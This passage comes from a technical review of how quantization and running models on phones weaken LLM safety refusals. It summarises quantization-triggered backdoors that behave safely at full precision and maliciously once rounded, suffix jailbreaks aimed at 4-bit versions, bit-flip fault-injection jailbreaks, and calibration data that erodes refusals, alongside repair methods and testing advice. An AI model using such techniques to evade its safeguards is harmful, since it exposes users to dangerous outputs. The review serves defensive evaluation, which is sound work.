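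The evidence for this account comes mainly from decisions other than refusals. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* examines agents that choose which tool to call. Only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were of a kind the full-precision agents never made. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests a model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text. At each bit width, rounding the model's weights reduced the margin of its original choice by a roughly constant amount, which grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. A straight line fitted to the margins predicted the share of flipped decisions to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. If refusals behave similarly, that would explain why 8-bit rounding usually affects them so little.

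Results in other languages also fit this explanation, since models should refuse by a narrower margin in languages that got less safety training. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. 4-bit GPTQ barely changed Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe answers in English (87.1% to 87.0%) but lowered it from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell by 4.6 points in English and 16.5 in Arabic. Some of these drops may come from broken answers, which did not count as safe.

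One of Kadadekar's tests does not support the account. It measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words and low when it strongly favours one. The change in entropy after quantization did not distinguish the dangerous files. However, entropy is a poor substitute for the margin, because a model that gives a refusing word 90% and a complying word 10% has the same entropy as one with the two figures swapped. A more direct test would measure the margin of every refusal in the original model and check whether those with narrow margins are the ones that flip.

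### Why refusals can fail while the text stays fluent

Xu and colleagues suggest why refusals can be more fragile than a model's general ability. They studied quantization of the KV cache instead of the weights. Producing fluent text draws on all of a model's activations, but refusing depends on only a few dimensions of them. If those dimensions carry a weak signal, the same amount of noise does more damage there:

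signal-to-noise ratio for refusing = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

where α is the average signal power in the refusal dimensions divided by the average in all dimensions. A value of α between 0.001 and 0.01 would make refusals 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, which is about what Xu and colleagues need to explain their results.

Unusually large values make this worse when many channels (positions in the list of activations) share one scale. Suppose one channel varies over a range of 30 and a channel that matters for refusing varies over a range of 3. Four bits divide the larger range into 15 steps of 2 units each, so the refusal channel spans only one and a half steps. If the refusal channel had its own scale, its steps would be 0.2 units wide.

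The effect of cache quantization depends on which layers hold the information a model uses to refuse. Quantizing the cache of a single layer of Qwen2.5 7B to 3 bits turned 68.8% of its refusals into compliance. In Yi 1.5 9B the effect was spread across more layers, and quantizing any one of 33 of the 48 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals. The number format also matters. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit floating-point cache in the server program vLLM, compared with 0.2% with simulated 8-bit integers, so an 8-bit cache does not guarantee safety.

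At 2 bits, models can stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi 1.5 9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate for safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

These results may not carry over fully to compressed weights, because common 4-bit weight formats already give each small group of weights its own scale. Kadadekar did find a similar weakness in AWQ and GPTQ files, though. The 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it appeared both in files that kept their refusals and in files that lost them, so it can't explain why some files became dangerous.

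### A small share of the weights

Karamat and Chamon tested whether refusals depend on a small part of Llama-2-7B-Chat in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (October 2026). They set to zero the weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but mattered less for answering ordinary ones. They measured the effect with 100 other AdvBench requests and a short test of general ability, on which the unmodified model scored 52.2%.

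| Where the weights were | Share of all weights changed | ASR, plain requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| Two types of layer component | 0.23% | 58% | 51.3% |
| One type, the MLP down-projection | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| One type, the attention output | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

The down-projection is a matrix in each layer that combines the outputs of the layer's neurons. Changing 0.19% of the model's weights, all in these matrices, made the model fail on about half of the requests, with little loss of measured ability.

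The result shows that a model can refuse less often without a matching loss of general ability, but it is less alarming than the small percentage makes it seem. In a model with 7 billion weights, 0.19% is about 13 million. Karamat and Chamon left the comparison with randomly chosen weights for later work, so it is unclear whether changing 13 million random weights would have a similar effect. They also counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can overstate the harm. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 43% to 63%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and all the changes were simulated in software rather than made by attacking a device.

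Unlike the experiment, which erased a chosen few weights, ordinary quantization shifts nearly all weights slightly. Still, the experiment suggests one way AWQ could weaken refusals. AWQ normally uses ordinary prose to choose which weights to protect, so it may give less protection to those that matter mainly for refusing. This effect doesn't appear to be large, since a large effect should damage refusals in most models, and Prasad and Pal's results show that AWQ doesn't do that.

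### Models that turn harmful when quantized

The damage described so far is accidental, but someone who publishes a model can also cause it deliberately. Rounding maps a range of values to the same integer, so many different full-precision models produce the same quantized model. A full-precision model can therefore behave well even if its quantized version does not.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models that write code. An altered StarCoder 3B wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, better than the original's 70.5%, but only 2.8% of the time after 8-bit quantization. Its general coding scores stayed close to normal. An altered Phi-2 fell from 98.0% at full precision to about 20% in three quantized formats. Using 8 bits helps protect against accidental damage, but it gave no protection against this attack because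 the attacker had prepared the model for the rounding.

The same approach made quantized models insert chosen content or refuse harmless requests. These experiments did not test whether it could make models stop refusing harmful requests. Q-Misalign, an attack that Dong, Li and Guo published in 2025, is closer to that case. Agnihotri and colleagues describe it as leaving the model benign at full precision and malicious after quantization.

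The 2024 attack worked on simple rounding methods that users often apply themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the threat to GGUF files, showing that the format's complexity was not a sufficient defence. Across three models and nine GGUF types, the full-precision and quantized versions differed by up to 88.7 points for insecure code and 85.0 for inserted content.

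Hiding harmful behaviour until a model is quantized helps an attacker when someone tests the full-precision model, or reads reviews of it, and then quantizes it. That person may be an app developer quantizing it for thousands of users. An uploader who supplies a ready-made 4-bit file doesn't need this deception and can put the harmful behaviour directly in the file. Testing the quantized file can reveal the problem, but only if the test covers the hidden behaviour. For example, a test of refusals would not detect that a model writes insecure code.

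### An input aimed at the 4-bit version

With their suffix attack on Qwen3-4B, Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit quantization without touching the model. They searched for text that would make the 4-bit version comply while the original still refused. On 426 requests that they had not used in the search, the trained SORRY-Bench classifier gave these compliance rates:

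| Version | Without the added text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35.92% | 32.63% |
| Simple 4-bit | 44.13% | 46.24% |
| Gap | 8.22 points | 13.62 points |

The gap widened by 5.4 points, but 3.3 points came from the original model refusing more often. The 4-bit version's compliance rose by only 2.1 points, or nine requests. If the four sets of answers were independent, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the widening could easily be due to chance. On the 24 requests used in the search, the gap with the added text was 25 points, which suggests much of the effect did not carry over to new requests.

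The added text clearly changed how replies began. In a sample of 64 requests, it raised the number of 4-bit replies that opened with "Sure" from 2 to 37, and the number of replies from the original model that opened with a refusal from 14 to 33. Quantization had therefore changed how the model reacted to the same text. But many of the replies that opened agreeably contained nothing harmful, so the first words do not reliably show whether a reply is harmful. So far, the attack is better evidence that the two versions need separate tests than that 4-bit models face a serious new danger.

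### Faults in memory

Physical faults or deliberate interference can flip individual bits in a device's memory and so change a model's stored weights. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) simulated targeted flips in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4-mini. Before the flips, the models' attack success rates (ASRs) were between 3.8% and 17.6%. The table shows the range of ASRs across the three models.

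| Weight format | ASR after 25 flipped bits | ASR after 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 79.2% to 91.8% | 84.9% to 93.1% |
| 8-bit floating point | 3.1% to 17.0% | 1.3% to 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer | 25.8% to 51.6% | 74.2% to 86.2% |
| 4-bit integer | 41.5% to 84.3% | 81.1% to 84.9% |

Both 8-bit formats made the attack harder, especially floating point, but the 4-bit format helped much less. Integers should give some protection because one flipped bit can change a 16-bit floating-point weight enormously, while an integer can't leave its fixed range. That does not explain why 4 bits gave so much less protection than 8.

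Rounding can also partly undo tampering. Zahran and colleagues jailbroke two 16-bit models and then quantized them. At 8 bits the ASR hardly changed, but at 4 bits it fell from 84.9% to 39.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 86.8% to 62.3% for Phi-4-mini. Unlike the makers of quantization-triggered models, Zahran and colleagues had not designed their changes to survive rounding.

It is unclear how much of this applies to phones. The study assumes an attacker who knows the weights and runs a program on the same physical machine as the model, as on a shared server. A malicious app might be in a similar position, but it would have to get past the phone's protections and cause precise physical faults. Zahran and colleagues only simulated the bit flips. For most attackers, writing a jailbreak or uploading a bad model file would be far easier.

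### Retraining the quantized model

Q-resafe, the repair method of Chen and colleagues, uses the original model to teach the quantized one:

1. Give the same prompts to both models. Label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected, with no human labels.
2. Estimate how strongly each weight affects the answers, and select the most influential share. The default is 60%.
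3. Train the selected weights to favour the preferred answers, and round the changes so that the model stays in its low-bit format.
4. Repeat the selection from time to time, because the influential weights change during training.

The training method is direct preference optimization, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(a) ÷ P₀(a)) − log(P(b) ÷ P₀(b))])

where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one. P is the probability that the model gives an answer during the repair, P₀ is the probability before it, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the model must respond. The loss falls when a becomes more likely relative to b. Nothing in it refers to safety, so the method can only pass on whatever refusals the original model has.

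Chen and colleagues tried different shares of weights on a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, using harmless conversations as prompts. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness out of 10.

| Share of weights updated | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | None | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair recovers nearly all the lost safety in about an hour of GPU time, and it doesn't have to make the file larger. It is less complete below 4 bits, but the ASR was still well below that of any unrepaired method, at 5.9% with 3 bits and 12.4% with 2 bits.

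Chen and colleagues credit Q-resafe's results to its selection of critical weights, but their data suggest that the training matters more. Updating every weight gave the lowest ASR, and ordinary preference training without the selection did about as well as Q-resafe on two other 4-bit versions. Selecting weights mainly saves time. The training also did more than restore the original model, since it raised the MT-Bench score above the original's 6.65. A developer should therefore check that a model repaired this way has not also started refusing harmless requests.

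*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a different correction for models that developers fine-tune after quantizing them. The correction would project the add-on weights back into directions associated with safe behaviour.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Developers can also avoid some of the damage by not rounding the weights that matter most for safety. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues did this instead of training. Under varied sampling settings, the ASR of 4-bit Llama 2 fell from 30.3–42.4% to 18.4–30.6%, almost the same as at full precision.

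Al Hakim and colleagues choose the weights with a score that subtracts general importance from importance for safety:

safety score = sensitivity on safety examples − β × sensitivity on ordinary examples

A weight's sensitivity is its average squared gradient, which measures how much a small change to the weight would alter the model's error. The method calculates sensitivity from 128 examples of each kind, adds a similar score for fairness, protects the top 60% of weights by keeping them at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR on one set of harmful prompts was 9.7% at full precision, 9.0% with ordinary AWQ and 7.3% with protection. On another set it was 6.1%, 6.0% and 4.3%. Ordinary AWQ did not raise the ASR on either set, so the lower rates with protection do not show that it repairs damage from quantization.

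The largest gains seem too large to be repairs. On Korean requests, Llama's share of safe answers was 15.2% at full precision, 9.6% with AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic the figures were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. Keeping most of the original weights should bring a model back towards its original behaviour, but the protected model scored more than 50 points above full precision in both languages. Perhaps the mixture of precisions made the model refuse more requests of all kinds in those languages, or some other setting differed. Testing matched harmless requests in Korean and Arabic would help distinguish these explanations.

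Memory is a bigger obstacle on a phone. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

so a model with 8 billion weights needs 11.2 GB instead of 4 GB, before counting the record of which weights are which. An ordinary 8-bit version needs about 8 GB and usually keeps its refusals anyway. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried protecting 20% of the weights, which averages 6.4 bits. The ASRs stayed low at 4.8% and 6.7%, but accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell by 2.7 points. That is more practical, though the phone's processor would also have to handle the mixture efficiently. It would be useful to know whether protecting a random 20% works just as well.

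Xu and colleagues repair a compressed KV cache using much less memory. They quantize one layer at a time to find which layers cause the lost refusals, then test whether giving each channel its own scale helps in the worst layer. Depending on the result, they use finer scales, keep a few layers at 16 bits, or do both. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and requires no training. It recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and typically used 0% to 7% more memory, but it doesn't repair damage from quantizing the weights.

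### Choosing the calibration data

Choosing calibration data carefully takes almost no extra effort, but it prevents damage more than it repairs it. It matters most for methods that also fine-tune the model on that data. Removing openly harmful examples is not enough. Chen and colleagues tested ten conversations in which the requests were harmless but the answers encouraged the model to take on an obedient role. With the three methods that fine-tune, the ASR of 4-bit Llama 2 rose to between 75.5% and 83.4%, about as high as with openly harmful examples. A filter that looks for dangerous topics could miss such conversations.

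Even when trained on 100 harmful examples, Q-resafe models had an attack success rate only 13.6 points above the original model's for Llama 2 and 1.8 points above it for Gemma. With the worst of the other methods, the rate rose by 92.3 and 66.7 points.

AWQ and GPTQ do not fine-tune, but one could add harmful requests and proper refusals to their sample text so that they treat the weights behind refusals as important. Karamat and Chamon's result gives some reason to expect this to help. It would be easy to try on one of the files that lost the most refusals.

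### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Since internal measurements did not identify the dangerous files, Kadadekar's screen relies on the wording of their refusals instead. In the damaged files, the openings became more varied and the refusal-like answers longer. The screen measures variety in two ways, by the number of different openings and by how evenly they are distributed. With the share of the most common opening and the average length, that makes four changes from the original model. Each change gets a value from 0 to 1 according to its size among the 45 quantized versions, and

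screen score = w₁ × change₁ + w₂ × change₂ + w₃ × change₃ + w₄ × change₄

where each weight w depends on how closely that change tracked the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk.

To check the screen, Kadadekar left out each version in turn and recalculated the weights from the other 44. The screen still flagged all ten dangerous files, but its features and 0.10 cutoff had been chosen using all 45 versions. Even ignoring that, flagging ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Using only the number of different openings, the screen flagged nine of the ten, so the other three features added only one file.

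The screen may also be detecting differences in software. It flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ files, which ran in different programs from the GGUF files, and a different chat template could change the wording of refusals even without rounding. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the screen before using it with other software. To recalibrate it, a developer would first have to run the full safety test on several quantized models in the new program.

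## Does a test on a server show what the phone will do?

Researchers usually test phone-sized models on servers or desktop computers, which are faster and have no quotas. Average scores will probably be similar on a phone that runs the same model file in the same software with the same settings. Individual answers are less likely to match, and changing only the software can shift a jailbreak success rate by several percentage points. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusals on a phone and a server with identical weights, so most of the evidence comes from tests of ability.

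### What can differ

| Difference | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Weight file | The phone's software may need a different format or type of quantization |
| Chat template and system prompt | Different text around the user's message gives the model a different prompt |
| Runtime | Programs have different default settings for randomness, answer length and repetition |
| Order of arithmetic | Processors add the same numbers in different orders and round differently |
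| Precision of activations and cache | A phone's GPU may calculate with 16 bits where its CPU uses 32 |
| Context limit | The phone may reject or cut a long prompt that the server accepts |
| Filters | Either side may block requests or answers that the other lets through |

It is easy to test the wrong weight file because "4-bit" covers several formats. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compressed the same weights into three nominally 4-bit formats and had the models sort requests into 151 categories. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.538 as a Q4_K_M file in llama.cpp, 0.351 in the default format of MNN, another phone runtime, and 0.557 in a finer MNN format. The llama.cpp version on their phones could not run Q4_K_M files on the GPU, so they measured GPU speed with a simpler format, Q4_0. Someone who tests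 the popular Q4_K_M file on a server may therefore be testing different weights from the ones on the phone.

Ren (2026) tested *MAM-AI*, a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs Gemma 4 E4B on an Android device. The model's internal reasoning sometimes leaked into its answers on a server cluster, which Ren attributes to the cluster's chat template, but never in 669 answers on the device. In a safety test, a judge might mistake leaked reasoning about a harmful request for a harmful answer.

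Ren also found a failure that depends on precision and context length. When the device's GPU calculated with 16 bits and the context grew past about 5,000 tokens, the model wrote an endless string of asterisks, and it did so every time it got the same prompt. The model answered normally on the CPU, which used 32 bits, and on the GPU when Ren switched it to 32 bits. MAM-AI therefore limits the context to 4,096 tokens, and its runtime rejects longer prompts. Because of this failure, a jailbreak spread over a long conversation could fail on a phone's GPU for reasons unrelated to safety, yet work on the same phone's CPU.

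Differences in filters can make a model look safer or less safe in a server test than it is on a phone. A company that hosts an open model may add its own moderation, whereas apps that use an on-device model typically show its output directly, with no server moderation, according to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of Apple's model. Conversely, a server test of Gemma 4's open weights leaves out AICore's filters.

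### How rounding can change a whole answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 16-bit floating point can't represent 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. A language model adds up thousands of products at every layer, and different processors and runtimes group them differently.

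The resulting differences in token scores are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose that on the server, the first word of a refusal scores 14.02 and the first word of a compliant answer scores 14.01. If all other words have negligible probability, these two have probabilities of 50.2% and 49.8%, and greedy decoding picks the refusal. On the phone, rounding changes the scores to 14.01 and 14.03, so the compliant word now has a probability of 50.5% and is picked instead. Every later token depends on this first word, so the full response may be an apology on the server and a set of instructions on the phone. If the refusal had led by 2 points, the same shift would not have changed which word was picked.

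A model on a server can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, with greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, because a server processes several requests together and the mix of requests affects the order of the arithmetic. Most of the differences were only in wording. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Results from a phone can't be expected to match a server's results more closely than repeated runs on the server match each other.

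### Changing only the runtime

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the runtime matters when nothing else changes. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion weights in five runtimes, and in Hugging Face's Transformers library as a reference. All the runs used 16-bit weights, the same type of server GPU, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They also filled in the chat template themselves so the runtimes could not use different ones.

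For two of the models, they also measured attack success rates (ASRs) on JailbreakBench. The ASR of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the runtime, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks in every runtime. In vLLM, for example, DeepSeek's ASR was 51.8% and Llama's was 2.0%. A model that complies about half the time is probably near the threshold between complying and refusing on many more prompts, so changing the runtime can change more of its responses.

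The 8.9-point gap is between the highest and lowest of six results, so two runtimes picked at random would usually differ by less. If Pape and colleagues used each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours once, the gap amounts to about nine behaviours, and another set of prompts might give a noticeably different figure.

The same DeepSeek model showed a larger gap in mathematics, and the researchers traced its causes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 78.5% in Transformers, 78.2% in llama.cpp and 61.9% in Ollama, even though Ollama uses llama.cpp internally. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and applied a default penalty to repeated words. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Together these gains exceed the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects must overlap.

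Pape and colleagues looked for causes using only mathematics and science questions, so it is unclear how much of the jailbreak gap would remain if every runtime had the same defaults. Ollama's repetition penalty could also have contributed to the differences in Kadadekar's tests, where only the GGUF files ran in Ollama. Because the penalty discourages loops, it might make a heavily compressed model look more coherent in Ollama than in a phone app without it.

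Some differences remained after the researchers had aligned the defaults. Ollama saves time by reusing earlier calculations for the start of a prompt. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a science test, by 3.5 points, or seven of its 198 questions. Small rounding differences built up from layer to layer until a different token became the most likely, so no single layer was responsible for such changes.

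In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (August 2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues tested three models closer to phone size on knowledge and social bias. All ran at 16 bits with greedy decoding. The table shows how far the scores moved on average, in points out of 100, when the models ran through another program instead of directly in Transformers.

| Model | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
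|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain, a library for building apps, used the same weights and underlying engine as the reference, so the 4.9-point change for Llama must come from how LangChain prepares the prompt, not from rounding. vLLM made the largest difference for Qwen but hardly affected the other two models. A runtime that reproduces one model faithfully may therefore not do so for another. The Ollama column also includes the effect of a separate conversion of the weights to GGUF.

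Masoudian and colleagues then let each program use its own default settings. The variance between programs rose from 0.00074 under greedy decoding to 0.00190, so greedy decoding leaves about 39% of the variance that a user of the defaults would see. The rest comes from random sampling and from the defaults themselves, some of which would ruin a safety test. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. Sixteen tokens are barely enough for a model to start agreeing to a request, so a judge would find almost nothing harmful.

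### The same model on a phone and a server

Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026) ran the same 8-bit file of Qwen3.5-0.8B on a POCO F6 phone and on a server, with greedy decoding. They gave both the same 180 questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The phone answered 70 correctly and the server 73, and 171 questions had the same result on both. The comparison appears in their paper on *Nexus*, a system that chooses models for devices and sends test jobs to them.

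These figures are enough to work out how the other questions split:

flips = 180 − 171 = 9

right only on the server + right only on the phone = 9

right only on the server − right only on the phone = 73 − 70 = 3

Six flips favoured the server and three favoured the phone. The scores differ by 1.7 percentage points, but the verdicts differ on 5% of the questions. Comparing only the averages misses six of the nine flips, because the three in the phone's favour cancel three in the server's.

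The number of flips also shows how precise the comparison is. When flips are rare, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is roughly

√flips ÷ number of questions = √9 ÷ 180 = 1.7 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1.6 points better on the phone to 4.9 points worse. There may be no real difference, but the result doesn't rule out one large enough to matter in a safety test. Flips were more common in mathematics and programming (six of 80) than in questions with a one-letter answer (three of 100). Rounding has more chances to change a longer answer, but with so few flips this pattern could be due to chance.

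Larger tests on other hardware show the same cancellation. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about drone missions to test identical 4-bit files on a Mac and a small Qualcomm computer board. The board's processor and GPU are similar in kind to a phone's.

| Model and devices | Questions | Correct on server or Mac | Correct on phone or board | Flips in correctness | Share of flips that cancel |
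|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, server and phone | 180 | 73 | 70 | 9 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Mac and board | 2,000 | 822 | 821 | 25 | 96% |
| LFM2 2.6B, Mac and board | 2,000 | 1,386 | 1,366 | 138 | 86% |

LFM2 answered 224 questions, about one in nine, differently on the two machines, but on 86 of them both answers were wrong. For each model, Michelson and colleagues then repeated 20 of the questions whose answers had changed, three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred each time. The answers still differed when both machines received the same tokens, so the template was not the cause. Repeating a greedy test on the server would therefore not have shown how the model answers on the board.

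Another test used a model that gives a probability for each possible answer. The model gave the same answer on the Mac and the board for 97 of 100 questions, but at least one probability differed by more than 0.01 on 32 questions, and the largest difference was 0.17. So a filter that blocks requests above a fixed probability could block a request on one device and allow it on another, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both.

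Li and colleagues compared a server GPU with a OnePlus 15 on ten tasks, most with about 1,000 test items, using a separately fine-tuned model for each task. On the phone's CPU, eight of the ten scores were within 0.0014 of the server's on a scale from 0 to 1. On the phone's GPU, seven were within 0.0022. The largest gap on either processor was 0.016, for spam detection, where the score depends on a fairly small number of spam messages. In their other experiment, changing the 4-bit format changed a score by up to 0.19, so the choice of model file seems to matter much more than the choice of processor.

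The fine-tuning may partly explain this close agreement. A model trained for one narrow task probably has fewer near-ties than a general model answering a disguised harmful request. Li and colleagues also report only scores, not how many answers flipped, so some disagreements may have cancelled out.

### Two comparisons that come closer to safety

Ren compared Gemma 4 E4B's answers to 369 medical questions on a OnePlus tablet and on the server cluster, using a different runtime and a different 4-bit file on each. A language-model judge rated whether the advice could hurt a patient.

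| Question set | Questions | Potentially harmful or worse, tablet | Potentially harmful or worse, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinical cases | 312 | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| AfriMed | 37 | 8.1% | 16.2% |
| WHB | 20 | 5.0% | 20.0% |

Ren concludes that the device is at least as good as the cluster. The large percentage differences in the two small sets come from only a few harmful answers, 3 against 6 and 1 against 4. Over all 369 questions, the tablet gave about 64 harmful answers (17.3%) and the cluster about 75 (20.3%). If the two sets of answers were independent, the 3-point difference would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The result still suggests that moving to the tablet didn't make the medical advice much worse. But the nurses asked ordinary questions, and the harm came from bad advice. A model can be equally accurate on both machines and still refuse more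 often on one of them.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) comes closest to an adversarial test. It describes a small model, also called MobileGrail, that checks each action of a phone agent and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised, including actions caused by prompt injection. A 16-bit version on a server GPU blocked 71.4% of violations. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a phone processor, an 8-bit version blocked 72.4% and a 4-bit version 71.0%. A variant with shorter reasoning blocked 72.8% on the server, and on the phone 71.7% at 8 bits and 71.4% at 4 bits.

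The other error rates changed more. The main 4-bit version wrongly blocked something in 10.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 14.3% for the server version, and let through 22.1% of violations, compared with 19.0%. Both changes suggest it had become slightly more permissive. Zhang and colleagues changed the weights, the runtime and the processor all at once, so any of them could be responsible. Blocking an agent's action is also a different task from refusing a user's request.

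### What follows for refusals

The direct comparisons by Shekar, Li and their colleagues measured ability rather than refusals, and the server studies that measured refusals didn't include a phone. No one seems to have compared refusals on a phone and a server using identical weights, though this would take only a few hundred harmful prompts, one model file and one phone. Until someone does, what a model will refuse on a phone can only be inferred.

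Some inferences seem fairly safe. As with quantization, refusals with a wide margin should survive the move to a phone, but those with a narrow margin may flip. Neither the phone nor the server has the "true" order of arithmetic, and there is no obvious reason for either order to produce more compliance. Flips should therefore go in both directions about equally often, as they did in the repeated server runs. If only the order of arithmetic differs, the average ASR should be similar on both.

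This reasoning doesn't cover the other differences. A missing system prompt or a coarser weight file can shift many decisions in the same direction, so their effects may not cancel out. The ability scores don't show how large those effects are, because quantization studies have found models that kept their text quality but refused less often.

Even flips caused only by rounding differences between the server and the phone stop cancelling out when a tester selects prompts by their server results. Among 100 jailbreaks that all worked on the server, any flip on the phone lowers the success rate, while among 100 prompts that the server model refused, any flip raises it. Optimised suffixes may be especially sensitive to the device if the search stops as soon as the model complies, because the resulting suffix may only barely work. If the server model refuses every prompt on a list, that does not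 guarantee that the phone will refuse them too.

### When a server test is enough

A server test is a reasonable substitute for a phone test when estimating an average or comparing two versions of a model, if the tester uses the phone's exact weight file and runtime version. The final prompt, including the system prompt, should match token for token, and the decoding settings, context limit and cache precision should also be the same. Evidence from ability tests suggests that the server average would then be off by perhaps one or two points. If quantization raises the attack success rate by 20 points on the server, a rise would almost certainly show up on the phone too, but a 2-point rise might not.

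A server test is not enough when the decision depends on individual prompts or on a very low failure rate. If an app's developer wants fewer than 1% of attacks to succeed, a few prompts that get a different result on the phone could decide whether the model passes. Long conversations and documents also need to be tested on the phone, at least on any processor that calculates with lower precision than the server.

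For many apps, it would work to run the full set of prompts on the server and repeat a random sample on the phone. The tester then compares the averages and counts how many responses change from safe to unsafe and how many change the other way. If most of the changes go in one direction, something other than rounding probably differs, and the template and default settings are the first things to check.

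Outsiders can't use this approach with built-in models and have to test them on the device itself, because Apple and Google do not publish the exact files and filters that run on their devices.

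## How can a safety test be run on the phone itself?

A computer can send prompts to a phone over a cable or the internet, let the phone write the answers, and collect them for scoring. On one phone with 8 GB of memory, 400 harmful requests and 400 matched harmless ones would take 2.5 to 4.5 hours, depending mostly on how hot the phone gets. Software for most of the steps already exists, but researchers have used it mainly to measure speed, energy and general ability. None of the studies behind the main tools ran jailbreaks on a phone.

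### Tools that already run models on phones

*MobileAIBench* (Murthy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an iPhone app that measures a model's speed, memory, processor use and battery drain, and a separate desktop program that scores the model's answers. All the safety results come from the desktop program. The researchers say the results are consistent on phones but publish no phone scores for safety. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, quantizing seven models from 16 to 4 bits changed their scores by at most 3.2 points, and the researchers conclude that quantization has little effect on safety. That conclusion fits poorly with another of their tests, in which TinyLlama's score for declining to reveal personal information fell from 53.0% at 16 bits to 36.7% at 8 bits and 8.0% at 4 bits.

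Mistral 7B's results are stranger, with a Do-Not-Answer score of 58.9% at 16 bits, 39.0% at 8 bits and 58.8% at 4 bits. Its scores for social bias and truthfulness also dipped at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits does less damage than rounding to 4, so rounding is unlikely to have caused the drop. A different release of Mistral or a different prompt format seems more plausible, but readers can't check without knowing exactly which file the team ran.

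Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) automated more of the work in *PALMBENCH*. Their computer controls six phones and two small circuit-board computers over USB, and custom apps on the phones fetch the prompts and simulate the user's touches. They also scored how toxic the models' language was (higher is worse). Llama 3 8B scored 24.0 at 8 bits, between 28.7 and 41.1 in four 4-bit formats, 64.1 at 3 bits and 46.2 at 2 bits.

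These scores are weak evidence of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model can explain how to make a weapon in polite language. It is also unclear which device produced them. The PalmBench paper says that versions above 4 bits did not fit in the phones' memory, so at least the 8-bit score probably came from another machine. Its tables also give Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B identical rates of made-up answers in six of seven formats, which looks like a copying error.

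Later tools measure performance in more detail. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) puts timers inside the MLC-LLM runtime to measure how long each stage of generation takes on Pixel phones. In the phone's most restrictive power mode, the timers slowed reading the prompt by 2.58% and writing the response by 0.99%, so a tester could leave them on during a safety test.

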